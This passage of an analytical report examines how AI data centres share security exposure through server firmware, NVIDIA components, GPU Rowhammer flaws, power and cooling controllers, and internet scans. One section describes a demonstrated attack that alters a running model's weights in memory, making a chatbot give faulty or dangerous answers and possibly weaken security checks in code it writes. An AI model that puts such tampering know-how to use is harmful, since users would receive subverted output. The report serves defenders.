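An analyst who hasn't traced the components can use market share only to set an upper limit on exposure. If a firmware family runs on 40% of AI servers (an illustrative figure), a flaw in that family can affect no more than 40% of them. The real figure will usually be lower, since having the product is only the first of the four tests of exposure.

Most sales figures are by brand, and a brand's share can overstate or understate how widely a piece of firmware is used. The share is too high if the brand uses the firmware in only one generation of its products, and too low if other brands use the same code. AMI's MegaRAC firmware, for example, appears in products from AMD, Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and NVIDIA, according to runZero's *Latest AMI MegaRAC BMC vulnerabilities*. To get an upper limit, the analyst has to add up the affected products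 of every brand that inherits the code. Sales in the past year are also a poor guide to older equipment that is still running.

A flaw can affect a larger share of sites than of servers. Suppose ten sites have 1,000 servers each, and a firmware family runs on 1,000 of the 10,000. If all 1,000 are at one site, a flaw in that family can affect 10% of servers and 10% of sites. If each site has 100 of them, the flaw can still affect 10% of servers, but it may be present at every site. Buying from several suppliers makes the second pattern more likely, which is one reason it doesn't always reduce the number of exposed sites.

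### Components that come from NVIDIA

Servers from competing makers can have different controllers but still share many of the components around the AI chips. Most AI servers outside Google's and Amazon's own designs use NVIDIA's chips, and NVIDIA supplies several other components with them. Operators should trace each component separately, because the components differ in who chooses the version and what an attacker needs to exploit them.

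The boards that carry the chips are the most uniform parts, because NVIDIA sells them complete or publishes the design. The server maker usually has to test and release any firmware update for them. NVIDIA's own products use more than one family of controller firmware. runZero lists NVIDIA among AMI's customers, and Moore lists it among the companies that use OpenBMC. As with other brands, the NVIDIA name alone therefore doesn't identify which controller firmware a server runs.

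Servers from different makers share drivers, the software that lets the operating system use the chips. Operators choose the driver version, so two sites with identical hardware may run different versions, and one site may run several. A driver flaw is normally useful only to someone who can already run programs on the server. Such flaws therefore matter most at sites that rent out computing time, and in attacks where the intruder has already gained some access another way.

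NVIDIA's container software connects containers to the AI chips. A flaw that lets a customer break out of a container could expose the other customers on the same server, but it poses much less risk at a site with no outside customers. Inference software handles requests from users, some of which come from the internet through the AI gateway, so a flaw there may be reachable even when the site's management network is completely closed. Operators often install inference software as a ready-made container image with its own copies of many libraries, and an old copy can remain in the image after the operator has updated the server. The exposed GPU-monitoring services that Markovic reported are also a shared NVIDIA component, and their exposure depends more on the operator's settings than on the brand of the server.

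BlueField is the component an ordinary inventory is most likely to miss. It is a family of NVIDIA network cards with their own processors, memory and operating system, and each card can have its own management controller. A server from any maker may contain one of these cards. Moore compares seven products, including the BlueField-3, by how far an attacker could get from a first connection towards control of the server. Even after an operator updates a server's main controller, the network card may still have an older controller with different firmware and a different supplier.

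### Changing a model through the hardware beneath it

In October 2026, Eclypsium published a demonstration, done with NVIDIA, of what an attacker who controls one of these components could do to a running model. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) says that traditional security controls can fail to detect the effect on the model's reasoning.

The attacker must already control a component with enough privileges to change the memory that the model is using. A user's access to the chatbot isn't enough. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the possible components as software, firmware, memory controllers, management processors and input/output devices. The easiest target is the host, meaning the server that runs the model, with its operating system and graphics drivers.

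The researchers altered the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, after they were loaded into memory. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that a compromised chatbot can give users faulty and dangerous answers. Many operators check a model file's signature before loading it, but that check doesn't detect changes made afterwards. The Eclypsium report calls this an "integrity gap" between the file the operator trusted and the model answering users (quoted in International Business Times, *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure*, 2026).

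Geller also quotes a subtler possibility from the report, that an altered model "could" weaken security checks in the code it writes. The report does not claim to have shown this. Eclypsium sells products that monitor firmware and hardware, so the finding supports its business, but NVIDIA had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate a weakness in systems built on its own chips.

In a count of facilities, the demonstration is best treated as the last step of an attack. It has no list of affected versions, because it depends on privileges that an attacker must first gain through other flaws or stolen passwords. The analyst first counts the sites where an attacker could gain those privileges, then checks whether any protection works while the model is running. A design that denies the host access to the memory holding the weights might provide that protection if the attacker controls the host,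 but a file check at start-up doesn't.

### Flaws in GPU memory

Some shared flaws are in the hardware itself. One is Rowhammer, in which intensive use of one area of a memory chip causes electrical interference that can change bits in a neighbouring area. Researchers had long known of it in the memory of ordinary processors, and since 2025 several teams have shown it in GPU memory. In each case the attacker must already be able to run programs on the GPU.

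University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes the first of these studies, GPUHammer. The team tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, and found that changing one bit in a model's weights could ruin its accuracy. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, reports a case where accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1%. This damages the model's performance but doesn't give the attacker control of the server.

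*Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that two teams, working independently on two NVIDIA Ampere-generation cards, took full control of the host by changing bits in the cards' GDDR memory. One team called its attack GDDRHammer. Both attacks worked only when the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of the server's memory a device can use, was off. According to the article, it is off by default in the start-up settings, so operators need to check it on each type of server.

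For a year, NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer had been to turn on error correction (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair changes (Amir, 2026, *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*). In August 2026, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported an attack that works despite ECC on NVIDIA workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. The researchers demonstrated a complete takeover of the host on the RTX A6000.

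| Study | Hardware tested | What the researchers showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 with GDDR6 | Severe loss of a model's accuracy |
| GDDRHammer and a second, independent study | Two Ampere-generation cards with GDDR memory | Control of the host, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | Workstation GPUs with GDDR6; host takeover on the RTX A6000 | Control of the host despite error correction |

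These flaws change how an analyst applies the four tests of exposure. Because the weakness is physical, there may be no firmware version that fixes it, and a fully updated card can still be affected. Osborne writes that no software patch can fix the flaw. This is true of the memory, but a setting can still block a particular attack, as the IOMMU does for the attacks in the two 2026 studies of Ampere cards. Until an operator replaces the hardware, exposure depends on who can run programs on the GPU and which protections are on. Error correction alone is no longer enough to mark an RTX A6000 as protected.

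These results don't show that the chips in most large AI data centres are vulnerable. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built differently from GDDR6. An analyst should record them as untested by these studies rather than as safe. A chip's generation doesn't identify its memory type, because the A100 in many older AI halls is an Ampere chip like the RTX A6000 but uses HBM. Some data-centre cards for inference do use GDDR6. To trace this kind of flaw, an analyst therefore needs the memory type, the exact card and, if the supplier will give it, the maker of the memory chips.

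## Finding shared components in power, cooling and building controls

An attacker can stop an AI data centre without breaking into a server, by tampering with the small computers that control its electricity and coolant supply. A flaw in this operational technology can affect sites whose servers have nothing in common, and an inventory of servers won't reveal it. The equipment often has no single owner inside the company. Tarre (2026), in *One in five data centre assets one hop from hackers*, notes that separate teams or outside contractors may run it, which can leave it out of the main security programme.

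### What the control systems do

Electricity enters the site through switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits. If the grid fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) runs the servers from batteries until the generators start. Power distribution units deliver the electricity to each rack. Many of these devices have a network connection so that staff can monitor or switch them remotely.

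Chillers or cooling towers cool the building's water. In a liquid-cooled hall, a coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps a separate coolant through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to the building's water. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) describes racks above 200 kilowatts that depend on this arrangement. The CDU's controller adjusts the pumps and valves to keep the coolant's temperature, pressure and flow within limits.

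A building management system supervises much of this equipment, along with ventilation and fire protection. Other software collects readings from the power and cooling systems and raises alarms, and some of it can also send commands. An analyst should record which software can do so, because an attacker who controls read-only software can hide a problem from staff but would need further access to stop a pump.

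### Why liquid cooling leaves less time

Data centre staff used to have some time to respond when cooling failed. A slide from Uptime Institute's *COOLERCHIPS Kickoff meeting* (2023) describes the older expectation that sites can tolerate a cooling failure "for minutes rather than seconds". Air-cooled halls warm up slowly because they contain a lot of air and metal. ASHRAE's *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, a call for research from the US society of cooling engineers, says that these halls typically had at least one minute, and often several, before servers had to slow down to avoid overheating.

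Liquid-cooled servers produce far more heat in the same space than air-cooled ones. *Resiliency considerations with direct liquid cooling* (Davis and Bizo, 2023) estimates how long different designs would last if the coolant pumps lost power. Designs with ordinary cold plates, in which the coolant stays liquid, would last only seconds.

| Type of cooling | Time before servers are affected | Basis |
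|---|---|---|
| Air | At least 1 minute, often several | Past experience, according to ASHRAE |
| Servers in a tank of coolant | Minutes | Estimate by Davis and Bizo |
| Cold plates with boiling coolant | About 30 to 60 seconds | Estimate by Davis and Bizo |
| Cold plates with liquid coolant, older servers | About 30 seconds at full load | Measurements cited by ASHRAE |
| Cold plates with liquid coolant, in general | Seconds | Estimate by Davis and Bizo |

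The 30-second measurement came from servers rated at up to 160 watts. ASHRAE called for research proposals, due in December 2025, to test chips of up to 1,000 watts each. When it issued the call, it knew of no published data on how fast coolant could safely warm in systems with high-density processors. The figures for current AI servers are therefore mostly estimates, though they agree on the order of magnitude.

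A simple calculation shows why. The temperature of a module rises at a rate equal to its power divided by its heat capacity. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses a module of 5 kilowatts and 25 kilograms, with a heat capacity of 500 joules per kilogram per degree:

5,000 ÷ (25 × 500) = 0.4 degrees per second.

If the module can safely warm by 25 degrees, it reaches the limit in about 62 seconds. At 10 kilowatts and the same weight, it would take 31 seconds. The example is for data centres in space, but the same arithmetic applies on the ground.

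Older liquid-cooled servers often kept some fans. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, machines based on its Rubin chips have none, so they cannot fall back on air cooling if the coolant stops flowing.

The time also depends on which part fails. If the chillers stop but the pumps keep running, the water already in the pipes continues to absorb heat, but if the pumps stop, that water no longer circulates to carry heat away. A flaw in a CDU's controller can therefore be more urgent than one in a chiller's, even if both have the same severity score.

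An attack on these systems would usually cause an outage, with little or no permanent damage. Chips slow down as they heat up and then shut off. There is little public evidence of actual attacks. The US National Academies cite a second-hand account of a hacker who shut down a data centre's cooling and destroyed many computers, but don't give enough detail to check it.

### Claroty's measurements

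The largest published study of this equipment is *State of CPS Security* (July 2026) by Claroty, a company that sells products to monitor and protect it. The study covers 750,805 devices at what Claroty calls "the world's biggest data center facilities". Claroty classifies 174,577 of them as infrastructure, which includes power, cooling, building management and fire protection.

The main finding is that 32,157 of the infrastructure devices, or 18%, were "one hop" from a system that made risky outbound connections to the internet. An attacker who took over that system could then try to reach the device. In announcing the study, Claroty (2026) put "nearly 1 in 5" beside the total of 750,000, which makes the number of affected devices look more than four times as large as it is.

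| Equipment | Devices | Directly exposed to the internet | One hop away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distribution units | 6,486 | 14 | 2,668 (41.1%) |
| Heating, ventilation and cooling | 3,695 | 1 | 1,204 (32.6%) |
| Power monitoring | 29,954 | 0 | 5,833 (19.5%) |
| Building management | 39,335 | 266 | 5,410 (13.8%) |
| All infrastructure devices | 174,577 | 993 | 32,157 (18.4%) |

The four groups in the table account for fewer than half of the 32,157 devices. There is no separate figure for CDUs, the equipment whose failure leaves operators of an AI hall the least time to respond.

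Claroty also found that 88% of building management systems used protocols that lack basic protections. The most common was BACnet, and another, Modbus, was common in power equipment. Both date from when building controls had their own closed networks, and neither encrypts commands or checks who sent them. Anyone who can reach a device that uses either protocol may be able to control it. As with IPMI on servers, the weakness is in the protocol itself, so a firmware update may not remove it.

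The 88% leaves out whether an attacker can reach the device, so it doesn't measure exposure. Multiplying it by the 13.8% in the table wouldn't fix this, because the devices near the internet may use different protocols from the rest. The two figures also have different bases. The report gives 39,335 building management devices in one place and 66,395 in another, without explaining the difference.

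The sample is a bigger problem for studying AI data centres. Claroty doesn't say how many sites the sample includes, how it chose them or how many ran AI. The data probably come from its customers, because its products inventory such devices. These customers may have better security than average, because they pay for it, or worse, if they bought the product after finding a problem. A few very large sites could also account for most of the devices. New AI halls may have newer firmware than the sites in the sample, but they also have more cooling equipment connected to a network.

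The share affected can be much higher when counting organisations than when counting devices. Security Magazine (2025) reported an earlier Claroty study in which 75% of organisations had building management systems with flaws that attackers were known to have used. In the 2026 data centre sample, only about 1% of building management devices had such a flaw. The samples differ, but both results could be true of the same group if most organisations have many devices and at least one with such a flaw.

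### The Vertiv and Trane flaws

In June 2026 Claroty published details of flaws in a Vertiv network card for UPS units and a family of Trane climate controllers, both used in data centres. Claroty's *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment with High Potential* (2026) says both makers had dealt with the flaws before publication. CISA's official notices are *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* and *Trane Tracer SC, Tracer SC+, and Tracer Concierge* (2026).

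| | Vertiv network cards | Trane controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Date of CISA's notice | 20 May 2025 | 12 March 2026 |
| Affected versions | Liebert RDU101 1.9.0.0 and earlier; Liebert IS-UNITY 8.4.1.0 and earlier | Tracer SC before 4.4 SP7; Tracer SC+ and Tracer Concierge before 6.3.2310 |
| What the attacker needs | Network access to the card, but no password | Network access, but no password for at least three of the five flaws |
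| What could follow | Control of the card, and loss of power to equipment behind the UPS | Control of the controller, a crash or disclosure of information |
| Fix | RDU101 1.9.1.2_0000001; IS-UNITY 8.4.3.1_00160 | Tracer SC+ 6.30.2313 for three flaws; other measures for two |

CISA knew of no public exploitation of either set of flaws when it issued the notices. When details of the Vertiv flaws came out in 2026, the fix had been available for more than a year, so operators who had installed it promptly had nothing left to do. But UPS cards are easy to overlook, and a card shipped before the fix could still have the old firmware if nobody updated it during installation.

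Claroty's *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers* explains that many UPS units come without a network connection, and that customers buy the network card separately. A list of UPS models therefore doesn't show which units have a card. The two Vertiv cards have different processors but run the same main applications, so both have the same two flaws. An attacker can use the first flaw to bypass the login that the second requires. One card can also manage several UPS units, so the number of cards can understate the amount of equipment at risk.

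The Trane notice lists versions before 6.3.2310 as affected, but gives 6.30.2313 as the fixed version. Facilities Dive reported the advice as "v6.3 or later". An operator whose controller falls between those numbers should ask Trane before recording it as safe. Owners of the older Tracer SC should also ask, because the notice names an upgrade only for Tracer SC+.

Trane fixed one of the five flaws by changing its own cloud service. This kind of fix can protect every connected customer at once, without any work by operators. But operators can't check the fix themselves, so they have to record Trane's statement as the evidence.

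Neither notice gives the number of data centres that use the products. CISA lists both companies' products as used worldwide, Vertiv's in the communications and energy sectors and Trane's in manufacturing. Other makers have similar problems. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *[Control systems] CISA ICS security advisories (AV26–241)* (2026) lists a Honeywell building controller among the products that had notices in the same week as Trane's.

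### How different sites come to share controls

The simplest way for data centres to end up with the same components is to buy from the same maker, but branding can hide this. Davis and Bizo found that server companies often ship their systems with their own coolant distribution units (CDUs), which are sometimes the data centre's preferred make sold under another brand. Two halls can therefore appear to have different cooling equipment but run the same controller software.

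Data centres can also share a weakness through their systems integrator, the company that connects and programs the controls at a new site. An integrator may use the same software template, network layout or maintenance account for several customers. A weak setting can then appear at all of them even if their equipment differs, and no supplier's notice will cover it.

Contractors also keep remote access after a site opens so they can maintain chillers, generators and building systems. If one contractor can log in to 15 sites run by six operators (illustrative numbers), an attacker who takes over its maintenance system may need to break in only once instead of six times. Tenable's *Securing data centers in the agentic AI era* describes a breach of a maintenance portal as a possible route to cooling controls. Tenable sells security products too, and it presents this as a scenario rather than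 a count of past attacks.

The maker can also have such a connection. Trane (2026) markets a cloud service for data centre cooling, with encrypted communications and an independent security certification. A large supplier may protect the connection better than a small operator could, but many sites still share it, so it belongs in the trace.

In April 2026 the hacker group Killnet claimed to have access to 120,000 UPS devices on 6,000 networks, after an attack that reportedly included a supplier of backup power. Claroty repeats the claim, citing the threat intelligence company Vecert. The number comes from the attackers and does not show how many of the devices were in data centres or whether the group could control them.

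Finally, developers copy whole site designs to build faster. JetCool, a maker of cooling equipment, cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that developers could standardise 60–80% of a site's infrastructure by using reference designs. The estimate doesn't measure how much they have standardised so far. If a company builds ten sites to one plan, a mistake in the control network's layout is likely to be in all ten.

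### The tracing steps

The trace starts from the physical equipment that keeps each hall running:

1. List the power and cooling equipment for each hall, including the spares, and note which UPS supplies the coolant pumps.
2. Record the maker and exact model of each item, and ask the supplier whether another company made it.
3. Look for controllers and network cards inside or attached to the equipment. Record their firmware versions separately.
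4. Record the protocols and remote services that are switched on.
5. Identify the supervising software, and whether it can send commands or only read.
6. List everyone who can log in from outside, including the integrator, contractors and the maker's cloud service. Ask which accounts or systems they also use for other customers.
7. Find out whether the site copies an earlier design, and compare the settings with those at the earlier site.

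Purchase records are less useful for power, cooling and building controls than for servers, because the builder may have bought the equipment and the landlord may own it. Installation drawings and pre-opening test records are better places to start. Operators can then walk through the plant rooms to find unrecorded network cards and modems.

Analysts outside the company can usually complete only the first two steps, using permits, photographs and suppliers' announcements. A photograph of a Vertiv UPS doesn't show whether it has a network card, let alone whether the card is an affected version.

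### When the backup has the same flaw

Data centres keep spare pumps, batteries and generators in case others break down. The spares are usually the same model as the equipment they back up, which makes maintenance easier. They protect well against mechanical faults such as a worn bearing, but a cyberattack can affect every unit with the same flaw. Claroty warns that many backups may have the same weaknesses as the equipment they replace, though it doesn't measure how many.

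Suppose a hall needs three CDUs and has four of the same model. The spare covers the breakdown of any one unit, but it doesn't help if an attacker can use one flaw to stop all four. If the fourth came from another maker, it could keep running after an attack on the first three, but it could carry only a third of the load. To keep full cooling after an attack on either maker's CDUs, the hall would have to install three from each, twice as many as it needs.

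Even then, the same building management system may control both groups, or both may use the same contractor. The operator therefore has to identify the people and software that can switch off the backup. According to Davis and Bizo, a CDU built into a server rack may have no backup, and maintaining it may require a shutdown.

UPS units need the same check. Servers with two power supplies can draw from two UPS systems, so they keep running if one fails. If both systems have the same affected card on the same network, an attacker may be able to switch off both. If only one has the card, the site still has the flaw but isn't exposed to a complete loss of power through that chain.

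### Protections that don't depend on the network

An attacker who controls a building management system doesn't necessarily control the building, because some protections work at the equipment regardless of software commands. These protections can stop an attack even when the firmware is old and the attacker can reach it.

Operators can set local safety limits. For example, they can set a pump to keep running at a safe speed if it loses contact with the supervising software, or use a physical switch to block commands that would take it below a minimum speed. Each limit only helps against the attacks it is designed to stop. A UPS may still obey an order to turn off its output, because staff sometimes need to give that order. Some safety systems also protect equipment by shutting it down, and Tenable points out that an attacker might deliberately trigger such a shutdown. This would protect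 the chips but still cause an outage.

Separate circuits limit how much one attack can stop, provided their controls are separate as well as their pipes. If two cooling loops have their own pumps, controllers and networks, one keeps running when the other fails. ASHRAE notes that in past studies a complete pump failure affected servers much sooner than a partial one, although nobody had confirmed this for high-power chips.

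Tanks of cold water give staff more time if the chillers stop. Wild (2026), in *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, modelled a power cut for the engineering firm Cundall. In one case, with no tanks and no backup power for the cooling equipment, temperatures passed recommended limits within seconds. Backup power helped somewhat, but tanks made the biggest difference. In the liquid-cooled design, they kept the water reaching the coolant distribution units (CDUs) within limits throughout the failure. The modelled temperatures were within 0.2°C of those in a live power-cut test, but the test did not cover an attack. An attacker who could also stop the pumps or close the valves would prevent the cold water from reaching the servers.

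Manual controls are slower than automatic ones, but staff can start a generator or run a chiller from a panel beside it, and with enough stored cold water they may do so before the servers are affected. They can't reach a coolant distribution unit (CDU) in a few seconds, so in a hall with cold plates, manual control is more likely to shorten an outage, sometimes by hours, than to prevent it. Wild describes a failure in Sydney after which the water became so hot that the chillers shut down again within minutes of restarting.

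Moving work to another hall or site can keep a service running, but it is too slow to be the main protection for the chips, so the servers need their own automatic cut-off.

An operator should count any of these protections only after testing it with the building management system disconnected. The test should include the spare equipment, and someone should time how long staff take to reach the manual controls.

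## Counting exposed devices with internet scans

An attacker can exploit a shared flaw only on devices they can reach. Researchers scan the internet to estimate how many devices attackers can reach from it. They send messages to many internet addresses, record which ones answer, and work out what kind of device is at each. Scan reports usually call a device "exposed" if it answers at all, but answering meets only one of the four tests of exposure, so "reachable" is more accurate.

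HD Moore's 2026 study of management controllers shows how much each step of a scan affects the count. His company, runZero, has published the scanner, so others can repeat the work. His slides combine figures from at least two runs. In one (run A), 126,151 hosts answered, and in another (run B), 125,430 did. A host is whatever answers at an internet address.

### From a list of addresses to a count of devices

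A scan needs a list of addresses to contact, and one option is to try them all. *Evaluating Network Security Using Internet-wide Measurements* (Gasser, 2019) describes a 2015 scan in which the team contacted 3.7 billion addresses in just under three days. That was nearly every public address in IPv4, the older internet address system. The team left out IPv6, the newer system, which has far too many addresses to try one by one.

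Moore started from Shodan, a commercial search engine for devices connected to the internet. His team ran 79 searches, one for each class of device, looking for clues such as the title of a maker's login page. One search by port number (a port is a numbered channel on which a service listens) was too broad and returned 10,400 records, almost all irrelevant. Adding the product's name to the search left 511, all from the right maker. Starting from a search engine saves time, but the scan then misses any device that the search engine missed.

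The next step is to remove duplicates, because one device can match several searches. Moore's team merged the results into 170,869 unique addresses. This total only approximates the number of devices, because a controller can change its address between searches and appear twice, and several controllers can share one address behind a gateway. Serial numbers identify duplicates more reliably, when devices provide them.

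The scanner then contacted each address on 63 ports. In run A, 126,151 hosts answered, or 74% of the list. The others may have moved or gone behind a firewall since Shodan recorded them, or been off during the scan. To identify each host, the scanner checked the host's replies, certificates and web pages against 148 rules. When two rules gave different results, it used the one based on stronger evidence.

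| Type of host (run A) | Hosts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Management controller | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Decoy | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unclassified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
| Serial console server | 6,345 | 5.0% |
| Power distribution unit | 875 | 0.7% |
| Other remote-management devices | 722 | 0.6% |
| All hosts that answered | 126,151 | 100% |

Moore's team searched for specific products, but a third of the hosts that answered were not identified as controllers. The unconfirmed share was larger in the full 2015 scan, in which Gasser's team received replies from 400,300 addresses but could confirm only 225,600 as devices that use IPMI, the older management protocol. Counting every reply would have overstated the total by 77%.

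The count also depends on the message the scanner sends. Gasser's team used a simple message that checks whether an IPMI device is present, and found 21.2% more devices than another project's scan, which requested a list of the login types each device supported. Some controllers respond to the simple check even after an administrator has turned off remote access through IPMI. The choice of protocol matters even more. In run A, 40,634 hosts responded on IPMI and 84,765 on Redfish, its successor, so a scan for IPMI alone would have missed more than half of the devices that Moore found.

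### Decoys

A honeypot is a decoy machine that imitates a vulnerable device to observe attackers. Security companies and researchers run large numbers of them. A scanner that doesn't distinguish honeypots from real devices will count them as vulnerable servers.

Moore's scanner applies nine rules to find decoys. Some are simple, such as checking whether a certificate contains the word "honeypot". Others check for combinations that a real device is unlikely to have, such as signs of two different makers' controllers at one address. Another rule treats any host with 12 or more open ports as a decoy, because the real devices in the study had between 1 and 11. When the team tried a limit of 10, the rule also removed real controllers.

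These rules can flag real devices as decoys and miss some decoys. The team dropped two other rules because they flagged real devices that shared an address behind a gateway in a colocation centre, a building where several companies keep their servers. Such mistakes matter for counting AI data centres because many operators rent space in these buildings. A carefully built decoy can also pass all nine rules. The 22% is therefore an estimate, and another team with different rules would get a different share.

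### Testing without changing anything

Once Moore's scanner has identified a real controller, it can check for known flaws, using only the checks designed for that maker and type of device. According to the slides for Moore's second talk on the study, the scanner's tests read from the device without writing to it, and it reports a test as inconclusive if the result is unclear. It stops testing once it identifies a decoy. The user can also turn off all login attempts, because logging in to someone else's controller without permission is illegal in many countries, even with a default password.

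Gasser's team took a more cautious approach. Their message didn't attempt a login and left no entry in the device's log that might alarm an administrator. They limited the speed of the scan, put up a web page explaining the research, and skipped about 2.1 million addresses on networks whose administrators had asked not to be scanned. The team received only two complaints during the scans, both sent automatically by security systems.

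These precautions make the count slightly less complete. It leaves out any controllers in the skipped networks, and a scan that doesn't try to exploit a flaw sometimes can't confirm that the flaw exists. A report should give the number of inconclusive results separately instead of counting those devices as safe.

### Internet hosts and company networks

Moore's team also examined 130,448 hosts inside company networks. In his slides, Moore calls this an anonymised private sample but doesn't say how many companies it covers or how the team chose them. If the companies are runZero customers, they may pay more attention to their equipment than other companies do.

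For run B, Moore compares the two groups by the share of hosts that an attacker could take over without a valid password. He gives one figure for flaws already known and another that also counts flaws his team had found, partly with AI tools. The raw comparison is misleading because the internet total includes decoys and the company sample has none. The slides don't give the number of decoys in run B, but if they made up 22.03% of the internet total, as in run A, there would be about 27,600 decoys and 97,800 real hosts.

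| | Internet, as reported (run B) | Internet, decoys removed | Company sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | 125,430 | about 97,800 | 130,448 |
| No password needed, older flaws only | 2,481 (2.0%) | 2.5% | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| No password needed, new flaws included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 29.4% | 38,119 (29.2%) |
| Gives out data that helps in guessing a password | 23,288 (18.6%) | 23.8% | 61,817 (47.4%) |

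With the decoys removed and the new flaws included, 29.4% of exposed hosts are vulnerable (28,785 of 97,800), almost the same as the 29.2% inside companies. This assumes that none of the 28,785 vulnerable hosts is a decoy. That is reasonable because the scanner doesn't test the decoys it recognises, but some unrecognised ones may remain.

Removing the decoys doesn't close the gap for the older flaws. Moore attributes the lower internet figures to "survivor bias". Attackers have had years to find the weakest controllers on the internet, and many owners have presumably fixed or disconnected theirs. Attackers and owners had not yet had time to act on the new flaws, which would explain why the two groups differ only on the old ones, although the company sample may also have a different mix of brands and ages.

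The 29.4% figure may still be too low for a fair comparison with the company sample. Nearly every host in that sample is a management controller, but only 82,455 of the hosts in run B's internet group are. If all 28,785 vulnerable internet hosts were controllers, 34.9% of the internet controllers would be vulnerable. The slides don't include the actual number of vulnerable controllers.

Other figures from the same project have also been published. An advance notice of the talk, runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, mentions over 15,000 controllers on the internet. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* gives 86,000, with 54% carrying at least one of the flaws. That share is higher partly because it includes flaws that require a password. The slides for Moore's second talk put the internet share at 8% before the new flaws and 21% after,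 using a definition that also counts weak passwords. That broader definition should give a final figure above run B's 22.9%, but 21% is lower, so the underlying data must differ too. Anyone who quotes one of these numbers should also give the run and the definition.

### Why the 2013 and 2026 totals don't compare

*Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management* (Bonkoski and Halderman, 2013) reported more than 100,000 reachable controllers, and Moore counted 83,659. In July 2026 the data centre security company Lava found 36,872, according to *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (Help Net Security, 2026). These totals don't show how the number has changed over time, because the three studies counted different things.

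| Source of the count | Date | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonkoski and Halderman | May 2013 | Web pages with the default certificates of three brands | Over 100,000 |
| Moore, reported by Dark Reading | 2013 | Servers at serious risk of takeover | About 300,000 |
| Dan Farmer, reported by The Register (2014) | 2014 | Controllers answering on IPMI's port | 230,000 |
| Gasser | 2015 | Devices answering an IPMI presence check | 225,600 |
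| Lava | July 2026 | Controllers answering on IPMI | 36,872 |
| Moore, run A | 2026 | Hosts answering on IPMI | 40,634 |
| Moore, run A | 2026 | Controllers identified on any service | 83,659 |

The first three counts were made within little more than a year, but the highest is three times the lowest. The lowest, from Bonkoski and Halderman's team, covered only controllers from Supermicro, Dell and HP. It also missed any controller whose owner had replaced the default certificate or turned off the web page.

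The IPMI counts are the closest to a consistent series, and they suggest a fall of about 82% between Gasser's scan and run A. Some of that fall may come from gaps in Shodan, because Gasser's team tried almost every address and Moore's did not. Owners may also have turned off IPMI, or moved their controllers behind a firewall without updating the firmware, so the fall doesn't show that they fixed the controllers.

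Lava's total is within 10% of the number of hosts that answered on IPMI in run A. The two studies also found almost the same number of controllers that give out password data, 24,650 and 24,129. This agreement is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation if both studies relied on Shodan. Help Net Security says Lava used Shodan, while Techzine describes a scan of IPMI's port. Help Net Security doesn't mention the removal of decoys.

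Repeated scans with the same method are better for measuring a trend. In one such series, which Gasser cites, the count fell by 65,000 devices between June 2014 and December 2015. The non-profit Shadowserver continually scans for IPMI and publishes the results on a dashboard.

### Connecting addresses to AI data centres

To turn any of these totals into a count of AI data centres, an analyst has to find out who operates each controller, which building it is in, and whether its server has AI chips.

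The country is the easiest part of a device's location to identify. Techzine reports that about 39% of the vulnerable servers in Lava's results were in the US. Public routing records show which network an IP address belongs to. Gasser's team found IPMI devices in 7,580 networks, with about a third of the devices in 14 of them. Hosting or network companies owned seven of the ten networks with the most devices. This concentration makes warnings easier, since a few phone calls could reach the companies responsible for many devices. But a hosting company's network can include servers that belong to hundreds of customers, and its registered address may be an office far from any data centre.

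Finding the individual server is much harder. In a separate analysis, Moore's team tried to match 87,735 controllers with the servers they manage, using 3.45 billion Shodan records and 2.2 million records of internet names. They succeeded for 2,758 controllers, about 3%. In the largest group of matches, anyone who queried the controller could get the server's address. A match identifies the server but not the building it is in.

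An analyst then needs evidence that the server runs AI work. The controller may show a server model that the maker sells only with AI chips, or the address may belong to a company that rents out GPUs. Either clue can be misleading. For example, a GPU company also has ordinary servers for billing and storage. It's safest to record the evidence for each match and report a minimum, such as "at least four AI data centres", counting only those confirmed by the operator or by two separate clues.

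Lava's study includes one clear case of an AI operator leaving controllers exposed to the internet. Its researchers tested two controllers at neighbouring addresses belonging to a US company that rents out whole GPU servers, under a published policy that allowed such tests. Both had weak factory passwords. Lava reported them the same day, and the company closed off access. One company with two controllers is too small a sample to show how common the mistake is.

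### Sites that scans can't see

Internet scans miss the controllers at any site that keeps its management network off the internet, as security researchers have advised operators to do since at least 2013. The controllers that scans do find belong disproportionately to operators who ignored this advice or made a mistake. An analyst therefore can't apply the 29% vulnerability rate among real internet hosts in run B to the world's AI data centres.

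Some controllers are on the internet without their owners' knowledge. Many server boards let the controller share the server's ordinary network port instead of using its own. If the server is on the internet, the controller may be too, and the firewall rules may have been written only for the server. Even a site whose diagrams show a separate management network can have a few such controllers outside it.

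A site that internet scans can't detect may still be vulnerable. The internet company Cloudflare reported that some of its firmware versions were vulnerable to a set of controller flaws, and that it had to install an update. An outside scan would have missed this because each of its management networks was accessible only from within its own data centre.

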